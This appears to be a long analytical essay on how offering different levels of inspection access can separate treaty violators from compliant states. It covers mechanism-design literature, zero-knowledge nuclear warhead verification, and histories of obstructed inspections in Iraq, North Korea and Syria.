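| Offer | Only violators refuse if $R$ is | Compliant party's loss, few / many secrets | Extra loss from violating, few / many secrets |
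|---|---|---|---|
| Full access only | 60 to 95 | 10 / 60 | 85 / 35 |
| Filtered access only, no routine checks | 15 to 60 | 5 / 15 | 55 / 45 |
| Both, with routine checks for filtered access | 35 to 80 | 10 / 35 | 70 / 45 |

Offering only filtered access is best for compliant parties. Offering both full and filtered access leaves them worse off, but it better deters parties with few secrets. This works only with the routine checks, because without them parties with few secrets would also choose filtered access, and nobody would choose full access. The checks also make filtered access less attractive to violators, so the accuser can raise $R$ from 60 to 80 without leading violators to choose it. An accuser that mainly wants to spare innocent parties should therefore offer only filtered access, while one that worries more about deterrence has a reason to offer both.

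In practice, the accuser has to guess the numbers. If violators are overconfident and think that filtered access would catch them only 30% of the time, they expect to lose 50 by choosing it, and an $R$ of 60 would be too high. If some compliant parties have more secrets than the accuser realises, an $R$ of 40 may be too low. A wider range of workable values for $R$ allows for larger mistakes of both kinds.

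Offering two levels of access does not help with a party that deters attack by keeping others unsure whether it has a weapon. Such a party may refuse both levels even if it has no weapon.

### Why the accuser has to promise leniency

With $R$ at 50, only violators refuse, and the accuser knows it. The accuser will then be tempted to impose the full 100 that a violator loses when inspectors catch it. But if violators expect this, they will choose filtered access instead, and 40% of them will escape. The accuser therefore has to commit in advance to a lighter penalty for refusing than for being caught, and keep that promise even though refusing proves guilt.

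A government may also be tempted to overlook a refusal, because sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. If parties expect it to impose a penalty of 50 only half the time, the expected penalty is 25, and compliant parties with many secrets will refuse too.

If the accuser cannot commit to a penalty in advance and scales it to its suspicion, as in the earlier illustration of disclosure costs, there is no longer an equilibrium in which only violators refuse, because refusing would prove guilt and bring a penalty of 100. In one of the remaining equilibria, violators and compliant parties with many secrets both refuse. The probability of a violation after a refusal is 33%, so the penalty is 33, just low enough for those compliant parties to keep refusing. In another equilibrium, everyone expects the accuser to treat refusal as proof of guilt, so nobody refuses and the violators hide among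 the parties that offer filtered access.

A treaty can make the accuser's promise more believable by specifying the penalty for refusal and letting a separate body impose it. An accuser also has a reason to keep its promise if it expects to offer the same levels of access to other parties.

### Mechanism design with evidence

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies what rules a principal, here the accuser, should set when other parties have private information. Much of it relies on the revelation principle, which is that whatever a principal can achieve with complicated rules, it can also achieve by asking each party for its private information, or type, and making it in the party's interest to answer honestly.

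Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when this principle holds if a party's type limits what it can claim. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes their answer, the nested range condition, as necessary and sufficient. The condition requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, the first can pass for the third.

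Inspections can violate this condition. Suppose a state with a small secret workshop can pass for a clean state, while a state with a large secret factory can pass for one with a workshop but not for a clean one. The accuser wants to punish only states with factories. If it asks for honest declarations and pardons workshops, a state with a factory will declare a workshop. The accuser does better to punish any state that declares a workshop. States with workshops will then escape punishment by claiming to be clean, which states with factories cannot do. The accuser gets the result it wants only by letting states with workshops lie.

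*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) shows that in a broad class of problems a principal does just as well without committing to anything. In one example, a dean has a single job slot that every department wants. Some departments stay silent, and the dean treats them all as average. A silent department that is better than average would like to prove it but has no evidence. One that is worse than average may have evidence, and the dean could promise to reward it for coming forward. But the only possible reward is a better chance of the slot, and the promise would defeat its purpose because the dean wants the evidence in order to give that department a worse chance.

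The result requires that all types of a party have the same preferences over the outcomes, or exactly opposite ones. The inspection menu doesn't meet this requirement because, with $R$ at 50, a compliant party with few secrets prefers full access, one with many secrets prefers filtered access, and a violator prefers to refuse. The accuser may also want to identify a violator even if that means being lenient, because it can then try to stop the weapons programme.

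*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives an example in which more varied preferences make commitment valuable. One of two types can send a message that incriminates it. Without commitment, the principal would give that message the worst possible response, so that type has no reason to send it. With commitment, the principal promises a middling response to the incriminating message and answers the other message generously most of the time and harshly the rest. The guilty type then does as well by incriminating itself as by hiding, and the principal does better than it could without commitment. Preusser also finds that a principal can gain by committing to act against its own later interests, sometimes rejecting a proposal it would then prefer to accept and sometimes accepting one it would prefer to reject.

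The inspection menu most closely resembles a model in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026). In that model, an agent knows its own type and chooses a test whose result it cannot fully predict, much as a lawyer may know whether a client is guilty but not exactly what a witness will say. The agent reports its type, the principal recommends a test, and the principal then acts on the result.

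The case for moderate penalties assumes that the accuser wants violators to refuse, as in the inspection menu. *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) instead assumes that a principal punishes a refusal to obtain evidence as severely as possible. The agents in that model do not know their own type until they obtain the evidence, so a refusal could not reveal it, and the best mechanism is one that everyone obeys. One way to reconcile the two approaches is to treat $R$ as the penalty for using an official option to decline, like a plea bargain. The accuser can then reserve its harshest penalty for parties that break the rules of the menu, for instance by accepting an inspection and then locking the inspectors out.

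### Ways to show inspectors less

In one form of filtered access, a party covers equipment unrelated to the treaty, as the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention allow. The cover can also hide a violation, so inspectors need some other way to check what is underneath.

Random selection limits inspectors to a sample. If one of ten buildings hides a violation and inspectors choose six at random, they find it 60% of the time, the same rate as filtered access in the example. But if the party's secrets are spread evenly over the buildings, the inspectors also see 60% of them. A party with many secrets then loses 36, plus 20 for the routine checks. The total of 56 is only slightly less than the 60 it would lose under full access. Random selection therefore works best when most secrets are in a few places that the party can shroud.

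Third-party inspectors can collect the evidence and tell the accuser only whether the accused party complied. This helps only if the accused party trusts them to keep the rest confidential, and Iran has questioned whether the IAEA can. The IAEA is also not fully independent of accusers, because it relies partly on tips from national intelligence services to find secret facilities (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

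### Checking a warhead without learning its design

The problem is most extreme for nuclear warheads, because measurements that could prove a warhead genuine could also reveal how to build one. One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead but displays only a green or red light. The warhead's owner, called the host, has to trust that the machine doesn't secretly store the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the light.

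In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the sensitive measurements. It uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing that number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out that number because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets.

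If the bags differed, Alice could prepare one pair of buckets with an offsetting difference, but this would work only if Bob left that pair until last. Her chance of success would be one in ten, or one in a hundred if Bob insisted on a second round. Bob becomes more confident that Alice is honest but learns nothing about the number of marbles.

When inspectors check a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles and preloaded detectors replace the buckets. The inspectors compare the warhead with a reference they already believe is genuine. In computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues' method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead component. Their 2014 *Nature* article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, also relied on calculations.

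*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the idea on blocks of aluminium and steel. The detectors form visible bubbles when neutrons strike them and contain no electronics to tamper with. The host preloads each detector with the complement of the image that a genuine object would produce. If the object is genuine, the preload and the image add up to the same bubble count everywhere, apart from random noise, as if no object had been in the beam. The system clearly exposed three of four fakes, but the fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline.

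The host prepares the preloads alone, so it could match fake preloads to fake warheads. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which preload goes with which object. Suppose that there are ten objects, that nine are fakes with matching fake preloads, and that a mismatch escapes notice 10% of the time. The host gets away with it if the one genuine preload happens to go with the one genuine object, or if the measurement misses the mismatch:

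$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

Two independent rounds would reduce the host's chance of success from 19% to about 4%.

Fast neutrons do not distinguish well between isotopes of the same element, so a host might substitute a lower grade of plutonium. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. The host adds a filter of undisclosed composition to the beam, so the inspector sees only the combined effect of the filter and the object. In tests with molybdenum and tungsten standing in for two isotopes of plutonium, measurements of about five minutes detected objects with the wrong mixture. They also detected a box that looked the same as the reference cylinder from the front by rotating it.

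More recent work has tried to make the equipment easier to trust. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes a search for a method that keeps the inspector in control of the detector throughout. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025), Sweany, Marleau and colleagues tested an imaging system in twenty laboratory trials, and its alarm rates agreed with their predictions.

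*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that replaces computer chips with about 500 ordinary electronic components, which are large enough for both sides to examine. The device shows only neutron counts from two agreed time windows. The difference it measured between highly enriched and depleted uranium had about a one-in-a-billion probability of arising by chance. To guard against rigged equipment, the inspecting side could supply ten copies, and the host would take apart eight chosen at random. If two were rigged, there is about a 2% chance that neither would be taken apart.

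If a check of this kind caught 90% of fakes and reduced a compliant party's payoff by only 2, the accuser could offer only that check, and only violators would refuse it at any $R$ between 2 and 90. The check would also reverse the worked menu's assumption that exposure harms compliant parties but not violators. Philippe and colleagues point out that the protocol guarantees secrecy only to a host that follows it, so a host that cheats risks revealing design information.

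These methods are not yet ready to stop states from using secrecy as an excuse to refuse inspection. Kowitt and colleagues have not tested their device on plutonium or on objects of the wrong shape, and they leave open how the two sides would certify the equipment. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. Until states trust the equipment, a compliant state may still refuse it for fear of a leak. Baker sees a similar need for trusted, privacy-preserving checks on the chips used to train AI.

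A warhead check also tests only whether the object in front of the inspectors matches the reference. A state with undeclared warheads in a tunnel could pass it every time.

### The Additional Protocol as a signal

The Additional Protocol addresses undeclared sites. Ordinary safeguards concentrate on declared nuclear material, and Baker reports that they repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. The protocol requires states to declare some non-nuclear sites as well, and it makes inspections of suspect sites politically easier. Baker knew of no major failure where it was in force. The protocol resembles a more intrusive option on a menu, so one might expect a state's choice to reveal something about its type.

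Pfundstein's undergraduate thesis, *Rewriting the Rules of the NPT* (2006), models this choice as a signalling game. A small state is either peaceful or secretly seeking weapons. A large state sees whether the small state signs the protocol, then decides whether to impose sanctions. Pfundstein concludes that the protocol separates the two types poorly because a state that declines it can remain in the NPT and keep receiving civilian nuclear technology; in terms of the worked menu, $R$ is too low.

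Suppose that 20% of states are violators, that all of them decline the protocol, and that the losses compliant states would suffer by joining are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If a state loses 2 by declining, 80% of compliant states decline, and the probability that a state that declines is a violator is only 24%. If it loses 9, 10% of compliant states decline, and the probability rises to 71%.

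The number of states with the protocol in force has nearly doubled since Pfundstein wrote, to a little over 140, so declining it is now less common and probably a little more revealing. But many of the states that joined have no significant nuclear industry and gave up little by joining, so their choice is weak evidence of how a compliant state with enrichment plants and military secrets would behave.

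Signing can be a weak signal too. Pfundstein took Iran's signature in 2003 to mean that Iran thought inspectors were unlikely to catch it. Another explanation is that signing committed Iran to very little, since it never brought the protocol into force and twice stopped applying it. A violator can sign at little risk if it can stop applying the protocol when inspectors get close.

Pfundstein proposes making states choose by a deadline between signing the protocol and leaving the NPT. In the thesis's model, either every state signs, including those seeking weapons, or only the weapon seekers leave. The first outcome resembles the worked menu with $R$ above 80, since violators accept inspection and hope to escape detection. The second identifies the weapon seekers but also ends their NPT obligation to admit inspectors, which is a serious loss, especially if they have already imported the technology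 they need.

Pfundstein also considers rewarding states that sign, for example with trade agreements. A trade benefit worth 7 for signing would affect a state's choice as much as an extra penalty of 7 for declining. It would also be easier to promise credibly, because the accuser would not have to punish anyone, and a state that declined would still have inspectors at its declared sites.

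## Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The Additional Protocol grew out of what inspectors found in Iraq. Before 1991 the IAEA had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without noticing that the country was within a few years of a bomb. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and of any lifting of economic sanctions. It banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the rest.

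Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1991, when it was hiding weapons programmes, and again in 1998, when it had no stockpiles left.

### The cover-up of 1991 and the disclosures of 1995

In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) describes how Iraq decided what to declare. Its weapons scientists recommended full disclosure, because inspectors could hardly miss programmes with thousands of employees. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, overruled them and had officials declare only what they thought foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment useful only for making nuclear weapons. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted it a few days later. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a car park with documents about the programme.

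In the same year Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved the destruction. That October the CIA concluded that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its future options open, and only secondarily because it feared exposure of its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers this a sensible judgement at the time, but says nobody seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

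In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years. In July 1995 it admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Kamil defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they packed their hidden documents and some centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Reid Pauly, in *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), quotes a later CIA review that called this "a genuine attempt to come clean on programs albeit while saving face".

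At the time, Iraq's disclosure increased suspicion. The documents showed that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, which inspectors had not known. This suspicion was reasonable because a state still hiding weapons would also have admitted whatever a defector was about to reveal. The historian Gudrun Harrer, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), blames Iraq's habit of admitting almost nothing except what inspectors would have discovered anyway. To gain credibility, Iraq would have had to volunteer something nobody suspected.

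### Palaces, air strikes and an empty country

UNSCOM now investigated how Iraq had hidden its programmes. That meant visiting military sites, Saddam's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization, which ran the concealment and protected Saddam. Iraq obstructed many of these visits. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to eight presidential sites on condition that diplomats accompanied the inspectors.

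By then Iraq had little reason to expect a reward for cooperating. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had said in March 1997 that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating on 5 August 1998. In October the US Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy. Under threat of attack, Iraq promised in November to cooperate again, but broke its promise. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) generally favour military threats as a way to enforce treaties, but judge that these strikes were counterproductive.

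In a recorded meeting shortly before the break, Saddam told his advisers he was afraid they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said.

### Rice's argument

In November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which demanded a complete declaration of Iraq's weapons programmes and unrestricted access. Iraq readmitted inspectors that month and submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December. In *Why We Know Iraq is Lying* (2003), Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, called the declaration a lie and argued that Iraq was proving by "both its actions and its inactions" that it was "a nation with something to hide".

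Rice compared Iraq with South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which had opened their sites and records when they gave up nuclear weapons. These cases show that some disarmed states are very open, but they are weak evidence of how often a disarmed government in Iraq's position would obstruct inspectors. No great power was trying to overthrow those three governments, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan had American help with disarmament.

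Some of Rice's evidence was also weaker than it looked. She complained that Iraq could not document the destruction of its VX, a nerve agent. Iraq would have no such records if it still had the VX, or if it had destroyed the VX secretly and got rid of the paperwork, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Rice added that Iraq's promises to do better could only be an attempt to stall, which left almost nothing Iraq could do that would count in its favour.

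### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, read captured documents and questioned officials. Its findings appear in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the other chapters of its 2004 report. The table combines these findings with the history of the inspections.

| Period | Iraq's conduct | What Iraq had |
|---|---|---|
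| 1991 | Moved equipment, blocked inspectors, made false declarations | Weapons stocks, most of which it secretly destroyed, and the remains of a nuclear programme that Saddam ended that year |
| 1992 to 1995 | Accepted monitoring but denied having made biological weapons | A disguised biological weapons plant, which it was expanding, and hidden records |
| 1996 to 1998 | Obstructed visits to sensitive sites, then ended cooperation | No known stockpiles or active nuclear or biological weapons programme |
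| 1999 to late 2002 | Admitted no UN weapons inspectors | Missile projects that would break the range limit |
| Late 2002 to March 2003 | Gave wide access but incomplete accounts | Missiles slightly over the range limit and undeclared intelligence laboratories |

The findings have gaps. Detainees had reason to lie because they feared prosecution, and the group could not prove that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons. It found a few old chemical munitions but no sign of renewed production. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, although there was no written plan.

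Iraq was therefore breaking some of the rules in 2002, and its officials were still giving the UN information they knew was false. It belonged somewhere in the middle of the earlier five-step scale of violations, but Rice's article placed it near the top.

### Protecting Saddam

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam. American agencies were supporting his domestic opponents throughout this period. Citing another scholar's research, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Palace inspections could also reveal how Saddam's bodyguards protected him.

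Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved palaces or security organisations. Together, these are strong evidence that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s to protect the regime. An outsider could not have relied on the choice of sites alone, because the Special Security Organization had both hidden weapons and guarded Saddam, and an Iraq that was still hiding weapons would have blocked many of the same visits.

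The explanation works less well for other years. A threat to Saddam's safety does not explain why Iraq lied about its biological weapons until 1995. Coe and Vaynman also claim that Iraq would have accepted inspections, and war would have been avoided, if inspections had not endangered the regime. But Iraq accepted far more intrusive inspections in late 2002, and the United States invaded anyway.

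### Keeping Iran guessing

Many analysts concluded after the war that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons. Some people cite as support the Iraq Survey Group's finding that Iran was his main reason for wanting to rearm, but wanting to rearm doesn't show that he was bluffing about already having weapons.

The best evidence for a bluff is what Saddam told an FBI interviewer in June 2004. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out, and that inspectors would have shown Iran where to strike. His account is equally consistent with a bluff and with an ordinary fear of exposing military secrets.

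Iraqi records are evidence against a bluff. In early 2002 officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British accusations, which a government that wanted to be suspected would have been unlikely to do. Braut-Hegghammer found that they hesitated because publication might breach non-proliferation rules, expose former suppliers or reveal details of Iraq's missiles. Pauly found no new evidence for the Iranian explanation in the captured records either. Saddam might have kept such a motive to himself, but this explanation has the least support of those proposed.

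### Past lies and disobedient officials

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq was trapped by its earlier deception, because both admitting more and continuing to deny would make the lifting of sanctions unlikely.

In early 1995, Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's most senior ministers, wanted to admit to the biological weapons, since Iraq had already admitted to so much else. Kamil replied that Iraq would then live with sanctions forever. Officials had disguised biological weapons as chemical ones in earlier declarations, so admitting to one programme would raise new questions about the others. Iraq compromised by admitting that it had made the agents but denying that it had made the weapons, a denial that hardly anyone could believe.

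Saddam also had trouble getting his orders obeyed. In 2003 senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate with inspectors. Some employees had hidden documents and centrifuge designs at home, even in their gardens, either to sell them or because they expected the regime to fall. The Iraq Survey Group separately found two cases of scientists who had kept uranium enrichment material, apparently on their own initiative. Most of the models described earlier assume that the inspected party knows its own type, but Saddam had to keep asking his officials whether Iraq had any active programmes.

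Pauly puts more of the blame on the United States. In his account, Iraqi leaders cooperated when they thought it might end sanctions and stopped when they concluded nothing would. Captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former American inspector asked them about old discrepancies in the weapons accounts, because they had assumed such questions were only a pretext.

These explanations cover different parts of the record. Iraq's fear of exposing its past lies best explains its false declarations, and the danger to Saddam best explains which visits it blocked in the late 1990s. Despair about sanctions accounts for Iraq's complete break with inspectors in 1998. Disobedience and the loss of records in 1991 help explain why Iraq's cooperation in 2003 looked half-hearted even though its leaders had ordered officials to cooperate.

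### How suspicious an accuser should have been

In 1998 an impartial accuser had good reason to distrust Iraq. It had used chemical weapons against Iran and had lied about its biological weapons for four years. In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, Pollack recalls from his years at the CIA that American analysts had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear progress before 1991.

Suppose the accuser put the probability that Iraq had hidden weapons or an active programme at 50% just before it stopped cooperating, and that 90% of violators would have stopped. If only 10% of compliant states would also have stopped, as Rice's comparison suggests, Iraq's refusal raises the probability to 90%. If 60% of compliant governments would have stopped when they expected permanent sanctions and suspected inspectors of helping to overthrow them, the refusal raises it only to 60%. The higher refusal rate is more realistic.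 American officials could have seen this without Iraqi documents because they knew their own policy towards Saddam, and Coe and Vaynman report that some intelligence analysts did raise the point.

If a compliant Iraq also had a 5% chance each year of restarting its programmes, the probability would reach about two in three by late 2002, after four years without inspections. That figure already accounts for Iraq's past obstruction, so an accuser who cited the obstruction again in 2003 would be counting it twice.

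Most foreign governments also thought that Iraq might have banned weapons. But the reasonable prior was lower for an active nuclear programme than for a few chemical shells. Shells are easy to hide, whereas a nuclear programme needs large plants, and inspectors had dismantled Iraq's. One in five would have been a high estimate of the probability that Iraq had an active nuclear programme.

### What the access of 2002 and 2003 was worth

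Saddam insisted on full access to avoid giving Bush "any excuses to start a war", according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). Officials had orders to admit inspectors even without Iraqi escorts. Cooperation was still incomplete in January, when Rice complained that government agents sat in on interviews with scientists and that Iraq was restricting reconnaissance flights.

Iraq's readmission of inspectors was, on its own, weaker evidence than Charles Duelfer suggested. Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it reported, called it a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004). But Iraq had also admitted inspectors in 1991, when it had much to hide. Suppose that, under threat of invasion, 90% of compliant states would admit inspectors, as would 60% of violators, hoping to escape detection. Admission would then lower the probability of a violation only from 67% to 57%.

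The inspectors' failure to find a stockpile or active programme matters more. The table uses the same invented admission rates to show the probability of a violation after Iraq had admitted inspectors and they had found neither.

| Probability in late 2002 | If inspectors would find 30% of violations | If 50% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Two in three | 48% | 40% | 21% |
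| Nine in ten | 81% | 75% | 55% |

Inspectors had a high chance of detecting any nuclear programme, and the prior probability that one existed was fairly low, so suspicion of one should have almost disappeared by March 2003. An accuser could reasonably have remained worried about chemical or biological weapons, but even one who began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had them should have become less certain as the inspections continued. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* argues that Washington and London disregarded much of what inspectors learned in four months on the ground.

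Some of Iraq's efforts to cooperate counted against it. Officials told staff never to mention nerve gas in their communications, so that nobody could mistake a stray remark for evidence. Foreign governments took such instructions as signs that Iraq was removing evidence. In early March Iraq began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 km. A violator might have given them up to protect something worse, but Iraq was losing useful weapons just before an invasion.

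The CIA later accepted part of the blame. The National Security Archive (2012) published a secret CIA review from January 2006 that faulted analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". According to Coe and Vaynman, the analysts' belief in active programmes in 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at hiding things, so analysts did not expect direct evidence and were not troubled by its absence.

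A better estimate might not have prevented the war. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, thought Iraq's proposals could have settled the main remaining questions within months. An accuser that mainly wanted to know whether Iraq had weapons would have had a strong reason to wait, since even a starting estimate of 90% falls to 55% if inspectors find nothing after having enough time to find most violations. But American commanders did not want to keep an invasion force ready through the summer heat, and historians disagree about whether weapons were the main reason for the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) contrasts scholars who emphasize the fear of weapons and terrorism with those who emphasize the wish to preserve American dominance.

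Bush later said he was puzzled that a leader without such weapons would risk a war he was almost certain to lose. This is puzzling only if Saddam could have avoided the war by proving his innocence. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Blix that the war would happen whatever either of them did. In March the United States issued its final ultimatum, which required Saddam to leave the country. Pauly reports that Bush said privately that month that the United States would invade even if Saddam left.

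## Other states that obstructed nuclear inspections

Iraq obstructed inspectors both while it was hiding weapons and after it had none left, so its record alone cannot show how often obstruction accompanies a violation. Since 1992, North Korea, Syria, Iran, South Korea and Brazil have also kept nuclear inspectors from things the inspectors asked to see. Most of these states turned out to be breaking the rules, but the proportion depends heavily on what one counts.

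### Rules for counting

A state counts here as obstructing inspections if it refuses access to a particular place or piece of equipment, delays access for months, or clears a place before letting inspectors in. Refusals count even if the state had a legal right to make them. A false declaration alone does not count, because it is often the violation itself.

A state counts as violating if it has banned weapons, or if it has nuclear material, plants or experiments that it should have declared. As before, the refusal itself does not count as a violation.

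Findings of non-compliance by the IAEA's Board of Governors are a poor guide to whether a state was hiding a weapons programme. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) explains that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, that the board's decision can be political, and that a finding does not confirm a secret weapons programme. Samples, admissions and what inspectors eventually saw are better evidence.

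This definition counts a fraction of a gram of uranium in a laboratory the same as a hidden bomb. A stricter definition covers only states that were hiding a weapon, or working towards one, when they obstructed inspections. Each case also has a date when outsiders learned what the state was hiding, if anything. Before that date the case is unresolved, however suspicious it looks.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

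North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, suggested that it had separated plutonium on several occasions.

American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from plutonium production. Samples could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had really made. North Korea said the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, something it had never done against a state's wishes. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

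North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, finally left in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It is well established that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium was false, but outsiders have never determined how much it had by 1992. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

North Korea's refusal added little to what the accuser already knew. Suppose the samples had raised the probability of a violation to 90%. If a violator were three times as likely to refuse as a compliant state, the refusal would raise that probability only to about 96%. Koch and colleagues argue that North Korea's leadership believed its survival was at stake and compromised only under military threat. A government with that fear might keep inspectors out of military sites even if it had nothing nuclear there, so the samples are much better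 evidence than the refusal.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km from Yongbyon. Some analysts suspected the site would house a secret reactor or a plant for separating plutonium.

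The United States, not the IAEA, demanded access. North Korea refused, then offered a visit for $300 million. The two governments settled in March 1999. The United States increased its food aid at about the same time, but denied that the aid was payment for the visit.

An American team visited the site in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and mostly empty set of tunnels. The State Department announced in June that the site contained neither a reactor nor a separation plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was poorly suited to either. A second visit in 2000 found no significant change.

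North Korea had about nine months between the newspaper reports and the first visit, long enough to remove equipment, but reshaping the tunnels would have been harder. The team's judgement about the tunnels' layout is therefore better evidence of innocence than the fact that they were empty.

North Korea was not using Kumchang-ri for what the Americans suspected, but it was cheating in other ways. It had still not accounted for its early plutonium, and American officials later concluded that it had been seeking uranium enrichment technology from Pakistan in the same period. Someone who took the refusal as a sign of cheating would have been right, but if the United States had bombed Kumchang-ri because of the refusal, it would have destroyed empty tunnels.

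The demand for money also suggests a motive for refusing other than hiding a violation. If an accuser will pay to look inside, a state with an empty tunnel gains by refusing at first.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It allowed the IAEA one visit, in June 2008, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria blamed the particles on Israeli munitions, insisted that the building had been a non-nuclear military site, and refused further visits. It also kept inspectors out of three other sites that the agency suspected were linked to the first, saying they were military.

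By May 2011 the IAEA had concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Its board found Syria in non-compliance the following month. Syria did not fully answer the agency's questions while Bashar al-Assad was in power, though it allowed some further sampling shortly before rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

The new government agreed to cooperate. In a letter of 17 July 2026, it told the agency that it had found undeclared nuclear material (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors came in August. *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that they found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, with the rest scrap and waste. Excavation at Dair Alzour had also uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs.

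ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could now establish that Assad's government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a plant that made fuel for it, and a store for the fuel and waste. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past* (2026) adds that inspectors saw a site where Syria had planned to separate plutonium from used fuel. They found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations, but laboratory results were still pending.

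Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has been more careful about Assad's intentions. In Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026), he says of Assad's government that "they didn't want the world to know what they were doing". But in Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026), he says that the government's intentions "cannot be judged", even though the reactor was nearly complete and of a type well suited to making material for bombs. The board closed the case unanimously on 9 September 2026. Farrey, speaking for Britain, told the board in *Syria* (2026) that one question remained open: where the uranium came from.

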